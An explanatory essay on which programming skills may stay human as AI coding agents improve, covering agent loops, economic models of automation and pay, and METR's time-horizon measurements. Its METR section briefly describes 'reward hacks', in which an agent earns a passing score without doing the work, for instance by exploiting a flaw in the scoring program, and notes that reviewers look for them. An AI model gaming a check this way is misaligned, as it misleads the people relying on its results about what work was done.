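# Which programming skills will stay human as AI coding agents improve, and how to train people to supervise the agents

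## What coding agents do and what "distinctly human" can mean

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task described in words, reads and edits a codebase (the files that make up a program), runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A programmer who works with an agent writes less code than before and spends more time telling the agent what to build and checking its work.

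This change raises the questions of which programming skills will stay human as the agents improve, and how schools and employers should train programmers to supervise systems that may soon outperform them, or already do.

### A refund button, from request to release

Suppose the owner of a small web shop wants customers to get refunds through the website instead of by e-mail. Before anyone writes code, someone has to find out what the owner means, including how long after delivery a customer may ask and who pays the postage. The owner may never have thought about how to refund part of a special offer. If the shop sells three shirts for the price of two, at €20 a shirt, and a customer who paid €40 sends one back, the shop could refund €20, the list price, or €13.33, a third of the payment. It could also refund nothing, since the two shirts the customer keeps would have cost €40 anyway.

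The answers go into a specification, which states what a program must do precisely enough that someone can judge whether the program does it. One line might read, "For each returned item, refund its share of the amount paid, and never refund more in total than the customer paid." Once the specification settles every such point and automatic checks cover it, the refund feature is a well-specified task, meaning that its goal is fully written down and a computer can check the result.

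The next step is design, which includes deciding where the shop records refunds, which part of the program talks to the payment company, and what happens when something breaks halfway. If the connection drops just after the shop's server sends a refund request, the server has no record of whether the money went out, and sending the request again may pay the customer twice. The usual remedy is to give every refund its own number so that the payment company can ignore a repeat.

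The next step is to write the code and its tests, which are small programs that run the feature on made-up orders and compare the results with the specification. Testing is one part of verification, which means establishing, by reading, testing or proof, that code does what people wanted.

The finished change goes into a pull request, which proposes adding it to a shared codebase. A maintainer, who is responsible for that codebase, reviews the change before merging it into the program. Release comes after the merge, when customers get the button. If the button pays people who never returned anything, someone has to switch it off, recover the money, explain the mistake and bear the loss.

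Agents now take part in nearly all of these steps. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) compares the traditional process with the emerging one. In the new process, a person states an intention and the agent drafts the specification. Agents propose designs, and a person selects one. Agents then write the code and tests, and a person reviews the code and approves its release to the live system. The comparison is one researcher's synthesis of an emerging practice, and many teams work differently.

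### Inside the loop

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (a system trained to produce text, including code) that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task description. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, for instance to open the file that handles payments. The harness carries out the request, in some settings after asking the user for permission. It then adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model, which starts the cycle again.

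When told to "fix the failing tests", Claude Code typically runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The loop that drives an agent is simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a minimal agent built for teaching and research, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. Most of an agent's ability comes from the model, though the instructions around it matter too. Ark's model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened, until Valente added a rule that it must read a file before modifying it.

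The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another tool request. Control then returns to the user, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains. The closing message doesn't guarantee that the code is right. In the "like" button example from Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result, and the person checks it by hand and writes the next instruction. The same guide advises users to give the agent its own checks and notes that quantitative ones work best. In the refund job, it is easy to write such a check for the rule that refunds never exceed the payment, but hard to write one for whether customers will find a €13.33 refund on a €20 shirt insulting.

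Supervising an agent means setting its goal, following its work, judging the result, and correcting it or taking over. The amount of supervision varies widely. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from developers who approve every action to agents that take a bug report and submit a complete pull request with almost nobody watching. Valente's own project, Ark, falls in between. Codex wrote almost all of it, and Valente reviewed all of the code before accepting it. Of the project's 150 commits (saved sets of changes), 55 reorganised existing code and 48 were for documentation, while only 13% added features. Ark is a small program designed for clarity, so these proportions won't carry over to a web shop, but they show how much work can remain after an agent has produced code that runs.

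### From compilers to agents

Programmers have handed work to machines many times. The first programmers connected physical circuits for each calculation. Their successors entered binary instructions with switches, and later ones wrote assembly language, which gives short names to the machine's basic operations. Compilers then began translating more readable languages, such as Fortran and COBOL, into machine instructions, and most programmers stopped writing assembly. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who recounts this history, describes the old skills after each step as "still useful but no longer essential", though the number of programmers grew.

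AI became part of most programmers' working day in 2021 with GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool that suggested code for the developer to accept or reject. Chat assistants followed, answering questions and writing fragments of code for the programmer to put in place. Agents became everyday products in the first half of 2025. By September 2026, more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, adds that the share is a minimum, since GitHub can count only the agents it detects. The figure does not measure the quality of the drafts.

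A coding agent is only partly like a compiler that takes English as its programming language. A compiler translates a program in which the programmer has already decided what should happen, and it does so predictably enough that hardly anyone reads its output. An agent usually starts from an incomplete request and fills in the rest. If it is told only to "add refunds", it has to choose a rule for the three shirts, and the owner may not learn which. Bhati points out that it may also take a different path through the same task on another run. So people still inspect what agents produce.

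### Three senses of "distinctly human"

A prediction that a skill will "stay human" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others at all.

- A capability gap is a skill at which people still produce better results than the best available AI.
- A comparative advantage belongs to whichever party gives up least other output by doing a task, even if the other party does every task better.
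- A reserved task is work that law, liability or choice keeps for people, whatever machines can do.

Suppose the best agent finds more mistakes in the refund code than any programmer the shop could hire. There is then no capability gap in reviewing, but the owner may still require a named employee to approve every change that moves money, because that employee can explain the decision to the bank, and nobody can sue, fine or dismiss an agent. Review then stays human as a reserved task. Google has a similar rule at a much larger scale. In April 2026 it said AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

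The agent may be better than the shop's programmer at testing the refund page on a few phones, and much better at rewriting the payment code. As long as agent time is limited or expensive enough to ration, the shop gets more done by keeping the agent on the payment code and leaving the phones to the programmer, who has a comparative advantage in phone testing despite being worse at it.

People can also remain better than agents at a task without being employed to do it. A veteran might still write a neater payment module than the agent, but if the agent's module works and costs a few euros, the shop will probably take it. Similarly, skilled programmers could often write assembly code that ran faster than a compiler's output long after most employers had stopped asking them to.

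The shirt rule is harder to place. An agent could set out the three options, and perhaps foresee their consequences better than the owner can. But the owner has local knowledge, for example that the regular customers are schools buying in bulk, or that a refund dispute went badly last spring. Much of this apparent capability gap is a difference in access to information, and it shrinks whenever somebody writes the information down. Programmers already do this in guidance files, which Robbes and colleagues describe. Teams store these files alongside their code so that agents can read the project's conventions and otherwise unwritten knowledge. Even if all the owner's knowledge were on file, the owner would still be the one entitled to choose, so the choice would be a reserved task.

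These boundaries move at different speeds as AI improves. A new model can close a capability gap. Bhati reports that the best systems resolved about 2% of the real GitHub issues in one benchmark in October 2023 and 78% of a filtered version by April 2026, and newer models have appeared since. Softer skills are affected too. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, the boundary around tasks that call for "taste" is shifting as models improve.

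Comparative advantage depends on prices and on what else the agents could be doing, so it can shift even when no model has improved. If agent time became cheaper, the phone testing might move from the programmer to the agents, and it might move back if more valuable work came in for the agents.

A task stays reserved for humans only as long as the people who can change the rule want to keep it. Changing a statute can take years, but a habit or a software setting can change quickly. For example, approving an agent's actions one by one was a reserved task, but recent versions of Claude Code have changed the default. Anthropic's documentation describes a starting mode for interactive sessions in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user, who can still switch back to manual approval. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and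 argues that coding agents supersede human inspection of code altogether.

### Why supervision joins the two questions

People will keep reserved tasks even if machines do them better, so training has to cover more than finding and teaching the tasks people do best. For example, the employee who approves the refund feature is supervising an agent, and may be less skilled at it than the agent.

For example, suppose an agent writes the refund code for an online shop, and the specification forbids refunding more than the customer paid. The code looks up how much the shop has already refunded on the order, checks that the new refund fits under the limit, and sends the money. The tests try one refund at a time, and all of them pass. Then a customer requests a full refund on a €40 order from two browser tabs at the same instant. Both requests look up the total before either has recorded a refund,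 so both find €0, and the shop pays out €80 unless the payment company blocks it. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which operation finishes first. Someone who has never written or repaired such code will see tidy code that passes its tests, but someone who has may well recognise the pattern and ask for a lock that makes one request wait for the other.

A good agent might catch the fault too, and more reliably than the employee. People may still be able to supervise such an agent, because checking a result can be far easier than producing it. Anyone who can use a spreadsheet can add up the refunds on each order every night and flag the orders where they exceed the payment, without reading any code. But that check finds the error only after the refund has gone out, and someone has to think of running it. The central question for anyone who expects humans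 to stay in charge of the software that agents write is which checks a less skilled person can still perform on more skilled work, and how well.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents raise coding productivity, but code review becomes a bottleneck that limits the overall gain. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

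Many programmers learned to review code by writing it and watching it fail. If agents do the writing, beginners get less of that practice, which may hamper skill formation (acquiring a skill, as opposed to completing a task). Experienced programmers face deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use. Some of Anthropic's own employees worry that the deeper skills needed to write and critique code will atrophy while the agent produces the output. A course built around what people still do better than this year's model may be out of date before its students finish. A course in supervision has to teach some skills at which the agent is already better than people, and its designers need to know which of those skills supervisors use.

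## What economic theory predicts about the boundary

Economists have long studied which tasks machines take over and how that affects the pay of people who do the remaining tasks. Their theories lead to different predictions about programmers, partly because they differ on what makes a task hard to automate and how much the tasks in a job depend on each other.

### Rules and tacit knowledge

The usual starting point is the task model from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They break jobs into tasks and ask which ones a computer could do. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, such as adding up a column of figures, and nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them down. Michael Polanyi described such tacit knowledge in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced programmer,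 for instance, may feel that a design will be hard to change later without being able to say why.

The model can be written as

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C simply add up, so one can replace the other, and no employer will pay more for routine work than a computer costs to do it. The bracket multiplies N, so cheaper computers make each hour of nonroutine work more productive. Workers therefore move towards nonroutine tasks. American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this well. Industries that computerised quickly cut routine work the most, and the model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. By this reasoning programmers were on the safe side of the line, because problem-solving was nonroutine.

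Machine learning moved the boundary because a system can now learn a skill from examples, even if nobody has ever stated the rules behind it. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI has "arguably overcome" Polanyi's paradox. Autor and his co-authors had allowed for this possibility in 2003, when they wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computers and mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development. Their examples of nonroutine work included driving through city traffic and reading a handwritten cheque.

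This change weakens the sorting rule more than the algebra. A cheap substitute still caps pay and a cheap complement still raises it, but we can no longer predict which of the two an agent will be by asking whether anyone can write down the rules. Tacit knowledge now protects a worker mainly when it has left no record to learn from. Millions of public programs contain traces of how good programmers structure code, while the details of last spring's refund dispute may exist only in the shop owner's memory.

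Autor and Thompson point out that AI systems mostly cannot pass their tacit knowledge on to people, which Autor calls "Polanyi's revenge". A supervisor may therefore never learn why an agent chose a good design.

### What machines can practise

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes in *Verifiability* (2025) that older software automated what people could specify, and that AI now automates what people can verify. He bases this on how labs train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works only if the model can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get a score without a person's help. Code with a good set of tests meets all three conditions.

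The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar argument in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

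Debugging has most of these properties once somebody can reproduce the fault. For the double refund from two browser tabs, a test can send two requests at once and add up the payments, and an agent can then try one repair after another. The score may still mislead, since a faulty repair of a race condition might pass nine runs out of ten. Finding the fault is harder to practise, because it may have affected two customers in a month and nobody can reset the live shop to see it happen again.

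Design is slower to score, and harder to score well, because much of a good design's value lies in how easily programmers can change the program next year. In an April 2026 talk, published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) described agents' code as often bloated, copy-pasted and brittle even when it worked. He had also tried and failed to get models to simplify a small program for training language models. He thought this was probably because training didn't reward elegance, or didn't reward it well enough, and he saw nothing fundamental to prevent improvement. Labs could test design, though slowly, by asking agents to make ten later changes to each of two competing designs and comparing the failures and computing time. The argument therefore suggests that design will stay human for longer, by an unknown amount, but not that it will stay human permanently.

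Requirements are the hardest of the three because people may not agree on what a good answer is. An agent helping Karpathy build an app let users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. It matched purchases to accounts by e-mail address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could lose the credits they had paid for. A test for this takes minutes to write once somebody has thought of that customer, but it is hard to know that the list of tests is incomplete. In the case of the three shirts for the price of two, people could have a complete list of customers and still disagree about whether to refund €20 or €13.33.

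Karpathy thinks that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of AI judges to evaluate writing. Such a panel might learn to predict what most shop owners want, but it would still have to ask or guess what a particular owner wants.

The verifiability argument is plausible, but looser than the word "law" implies. Nobody has defined a unit for measuring verifiability, so "proportional" can't be taken literally. Karpathy also thinks progress depends on whether the labs care enough about a task to train for it. The models' chess improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he credits to the chess games OpenAI added to the training data. Weakness at design could therefore reflect a lack of training as much as the difficulty of checking the work. Strong evidence against the argument would be successive models improving as quickly at design and requirements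 as at passing tests, with the design and requirements work judged by experts who didn't know who had done it.

Who checks the work, and when, also matters. A lab can train a model against an answer key that the model's later users don't have. Wei notes that understanding someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. A skill can therefore be easy to train into a model even when the resulting work takes a person a long time to check.

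Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory around that second cost in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. They identify work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify as the danger zone, where firms have an incentive to release output that nobody has properly checked. They expect this zone to grow because computing keeps getting cheaper and human attention does not. They also expect income to move towards people who can verify machine output or accept liability for it.

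Catalini and colleagues' forecast depends on verification staying mostly human. They argue that AI checkers give false confidence because the checkers share blind spots with the AI they check. This is a serious worry when two copies of one model read the same refund code, but a much weaker one when the check is a nightly total of refunds per order, which an agent could write once and which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. Where checks like that exist, verification gets cheap too, and the people who used to do it lose their premium.

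### A job without a wage

Suppose an agent can write 20 modules (self-contained pieces of a program) or 2 specifications in an hour, and a programmer can write one module or one specification. The agent is faster at both. But each specification the agent writes takes time it could have used to write 10 modules, while the programmer gives up only one module, so the programmer has the comparative advantage in specifications.

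Say the firm has 10 agent-hours and 10 programmer-hours, and needs 10 specifications. If the programmer writes them all, the agent can spend its 10 hours producing 200 modules. If the agent writes them, it spends 5 hours on specifications and produces 100 modules in the other 5. The programmer produces another 10, so the firm gets 110 modules instead of 200.

If the firm can buy unlimited agent-hours at $10 each, a specification costs $5 and a module 50 cents. The programmer produces one or the other in an hour, so that hour is worth at most $5 to the firm. The programmer still has a comparative advantage in writing specifications, and the firm would still gain by hiring somebody to write them at $4 an hour, but few programmers would take the job. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person's time has a best use, but not that it will earn any particular wage.

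If agent-hours are scarce, the result is very different. Suppose the firm can't get any more of them, and each module is worth $10. The firm now gives up $200 worth of modules for each agent-hour it spends on specifications, or $100 per specification, so the programmer's hour is worth up to $100. A forecast of programmers' pay therefore has to include a forecast of the supply of computing power.

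The 2003 model caps routine wages in the same way, but this $5 ceiling applies to any task a machine can do. Catalini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all measurable work and expect pay for it to fall towards the cost of computing, however much training the work used to require. Autor and Thompson consider the extreme case, in which AI does every task better and more cheaply than people and human labour loses all its scarcity value. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

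The ceiling applies only where the agent's specification can replace the programmer's. If the specification depends on a conversation the agent can't have, or the bank requires a named employee's approval, the firm can't buy an equivalent for $5. Pay then depends on what the work is worth to the firm and how many people are able and allowed to do it.

The example also leaves out the cost of passing work back and forth. Suppose an agent writes a web page, somebody tests it on several phones, and the agent fixes the faults. A programmer can do the testing in ten minutes, at a cost of $10, while the agent needs $14 worth of attempts. If those were the only costs, the programmer should do the testing. But if picking up the agent's work and reporting back takes the programmer another ten minutes, the human test costs $20, and the agent should do it instead.

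*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that a firm may do best to give AI a step at which people have the advantage, if that step is part of a chain of AI steps. The paper also finds that, in practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones. A skill is therefore less likely to stay human when the steps around it are automated.

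### How the bottleneck moves

A hypothetical project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go to writing code, 20 to specifying, 25 to checking and 15 to coordinating. The team gets an agent that makes writing code ten times as fast, and later a tool that makes checking five times as fast.

| Hours spent on | At first | Writing 10 times as fast | Checking also 5 times as fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing | 40 | 4 | 4 |
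| Specifying | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Checking | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Coordinating | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 44 |

Writing the code ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing it took no time, 60 hours of other work would remain. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

The table also shows that the scarce skill changes. Writing takes the largest share of the time at first. After the agent arrives, checking takes the largest share, at 39% of the remaining time, and after the checking tool arrives, specifying does, at 45%. Someone who can cut specifying time by a quarter saves 5 hours in every column, which is 5% of the original project but 11% of the last one. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to be the lasting bottleneck, but in this arithmetic the bottleneck need not stay there, and a training course built around checking could become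 outdated as quickly as one built around writing.

In real projects, the steps affect each other. Writing code faster can produce more code to check, and Chen and Stratton found longer reviews in firms that adopted agents. If checking rose from 25 hours to 40, the project would take 79 hours instead of 64.

Programmers may also need to write some of the code themselves to check the rest well. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. In the model, automating the first few of those tasks adds little output, because workers still do some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. If the team in the example kept 10 of its 40 writing hours for that reason, the project would take 73 hours.

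Work on a slow step isn't necessarily well paid either. Coordinating takes 15 of the last 44 hours, but if most people in the firm can coordinate, the firm doesn't need to pay extra for it.

### The O-ring model

The O-ring model multiplies the quality of each task, rather than adding up hours as the table does, so it suits work where one bad step can ruin the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer named it in 1993 after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, some of which a machine can take over.

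Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the mechanics. The worker has h hours for n tasks, and an hour spent on a task adds a to its quality. With the time spread evenly, each task reaches quality ah/n, and output is that number multiplied by itself n times. A machine then takes over k of the tasks and does each at quality θ, and the worker spreads the same h hours over the rest. Output rises if

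θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The last factor is less than one, so the machine can be worse than the worker was and output can still go up.

For example, suppose a programmer spends 10 hours a week on each of four tasks: specifying, writing, checking and coordinating. Ten hours on a task gives it a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, so output is 1. If an agent takes over the writing, the programmer has 13⅓ hours for each of the other three tasks, and their quality rises to 1.33. Output becomes 2.37 × θ, where θ is the quality of the agent's writing, so the firm gains as long as θ is more than 42% of the programmer's old quality. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain from concentrating on fewer tasks the focus mechanism, and it can raise the programmer's pay too.

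If the agent also takes over checking and coordinating, the programmer spends all 40 hours on specifying and reaches a quality of 4, so output is 4θ³. Without the programmer, the agent would do all four tasks and output would be θ⁴. The programmer therefore adds 4θ³ − θ⁴, which is 3 when θ is 1, 16 when θ is 2, 27 when θ is 3, and 0 when θ is 4. In this model, better agents can keep making the last human task more valuable until shortly before they take it over, so rising pay is poor evidence that a role is safe. A firm that also counts the wage it would save would switch to the agent alone sooner. Gans likewise warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. Autor and Thompson recall that human-machine chess teams briefly beat both people and machines, before machines did better alone.

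The weakest assumption is that quality rises in proportion to time, without limit. A programmer who has 40 hours to specify a program instead of 10 can talk to the shop owner for four times as long, but the owner may have nothing useful to add after the first afternoon.

When programmers become more productive, the number firms hire depends on how much more software customers buy. If each programmer produces twice as much and the price of software halves, the number of jobs grows only if customers buy more than twice as much software.

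Imas also stresses the number of tasks in a job. A firm that automates one of a job's twenty tasks still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, but a firm that automates the only remaining task saves an entire salary. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks. This is why Imas worries more about lorry drivers than about management consultants, even though AI can help with more of the consultants' tasks.

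By the same reasoning, agents should affect senior and junior programmers differently. A senior who specifies, designs, reviews and deals with customers still has those tasks after an agent takes over the coding, and should become more productive and often better paid. An agent can take over the whole job of a junior who only turns other people's specifications into code. A junior who also talks to users and runs the releases should do better than one who doesn't, even if agents take over the same share of their work.

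Researchers can test this by comparing narrow and broad programming jobs with the same share of automated tasks and similar demand for the product. If the narrow jobs fared no worse, the model would be wrong about programmers. It would also be wrong about seniors if agents saved them many hours but the quality of their remaining work did not improve.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) starts by comparing accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers automated much of the work in both jobs, but the outcomes were opposite. The paper reports that the number of American accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average inflation-adjusted pay rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

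They attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Computers took simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could ask for higher pay. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and record-keeping that had required training, which left them with counting and stocking, work that most people can do.

The formal model ranks expertise on a single scale. A worker can do every task at or below their own level and none above it. Each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and its workers must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Removing the expert tasks therefore lowers pay and opens the occupation to more people, while removing the inexpert tasks raises pay and opens it to fewer. Across 303 occupations, changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018 followed this pattern. When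 the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%.

Autor and Thompson use programming to show that the same task can be expert in one job and inexpert in another. For senior engineers, AI removes standard code, syntax look-ups and routine debugging, which leaves more time for architecture and difficult problems, so Autor and Thompson expect senior pay to rise. For juniors, writing working code was the expert task, so they expect entry-level pay to fall. They think entry-level employment may grow as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. The general model also implies that senior jobs should become scarcer relative to other work, because fewer people qualify for the remaining tasks.

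Falling pay and employment among junior programmers would count against the entry-level prediction, and hiring data can show whether both have fallen. That wouldn't by itself refute the whole framework, which also allows for occupations tending to shrink when they lose tasks, and this loss can outweigh the entry of new workers. Autor and Thompson also assume that demand responds strongly to price, and they acknowledge that saturated demand could be another reason the number of accounting clerks fell. A more demanding test would compare programming jobs that lost similar amounts of work but different kinds. If pay moved the same way whether the jobs lost expert or inexpert tasks, the framework would fail for programmers.

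The two models' predictions differ most clearly when agents take over a junior programmer's coding but not the contact with users. In the O-ring model, the programmer now has more time for users, does that work better and may earn more. In the expertise model, many more people can now do the job, so it pays less. Both effects could occur at once, and which is larger depends on how much the extra attention improves the work and how many newcomers can do it equally well.

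Both models also take a job's tasks largely as given, although firms can change them. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), also by Gans, models how firms decide which tasks to combine. A job's wage reflects its most expert task, so a firm pays expert wages for any easy work it gives a senior employee. But if the firm splits the work, the next person has to reconstruct what the last one did. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* gives further reasons why a job may stay whole, such as unpredictable demand and legal responsibility for the result. A complaint about a missing refund may turn out to be a customer's mistake, a fault in the code or a bad rule, and the firm doesn't know in advance whom to send. Gans expects software firms to separate oversight, customer contact and technical work quickly. If they do, "junior programmer" could disappear from the statistics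 while many of the same people keep working under another title.

None of this explains where the next senior programmers will come from. Catalini and colleagues call beginners' loss of practice the "missing junior loop", and expect it to leave fewer people able to verify what agents do. Autor and Thompson agree that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, but they are more hopeful. Medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators already give beginners supervised practice outside ordinary employment, and Autor and Thompson expect similar arrangements to spread if expert workers are valuable enough to justify the cost. That condition is hard to meet in programming. Training a senior takes years, and if agents become cheap substitutes for seniors in the meantime, the $5 ceiling will apply to seniors too, and neither the employer nor the student will recover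 the cost.

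## Timed tests of what agents can do alone

Economic models require estimates of how capable agents are and how quickly they improve. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives agents software tasks to finish without help and expresses the results in human working time. Most people understand a result like "as hard as five hours of a programmer's work" more easily than a score on an unfamiliar test.

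### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the AI has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

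METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates.

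An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

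where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the time at which p reaches 0.8, which is H divided by 4^(1/k).

In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. With that k, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than five minutes, though this figure extrapolates the curve well beyond what METR endorses. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

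The 50% chance is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's example is GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only about a third of such tasks.

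How much work such an agent saves depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take a programmer 16 hours, the agent has a 50% chance of completing it, and the programmer does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If a perfectly reliable check takes 2 hours, the programmer spends 10 hours on average. If the check takes 8 hours, the average is 16 hours, so the agent saves no time. METR can check an attempt quickly because it has written a scoring program for each task, but the refund shop would have to write its own.

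### How fast horizons have grown

The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 remained about seven months. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days (4.3 months), with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The next leading model was Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours.

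| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The same GPT-5 model's estimated horizon rose by 55% between the two versions of the test, while the two GPT-4 estimates fell by 35% and 57%. Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make progress look faster, which accounts for the shorter doubling time since 2023.

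The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the best models failed too few tasks to show precisely how long a task must be before their success rate drops. METR had 31 tasks that it estimated would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. With so little data on long tasks, small choices in the analysis matter. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

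METR's estimate of the growth rate appears to be more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human timings as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the timings were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages cover only people who finished the tasks, and including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate too.

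Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for an AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbed for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon on METR's chart was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

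### The November 2026 update

METR published a harder set of tests on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. METR still expressed a task's difficulty as the time a human would need, but the new set included some tasks far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

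The length of tasks that agents could finish kept growing when the answers were checkable. Drawing on coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

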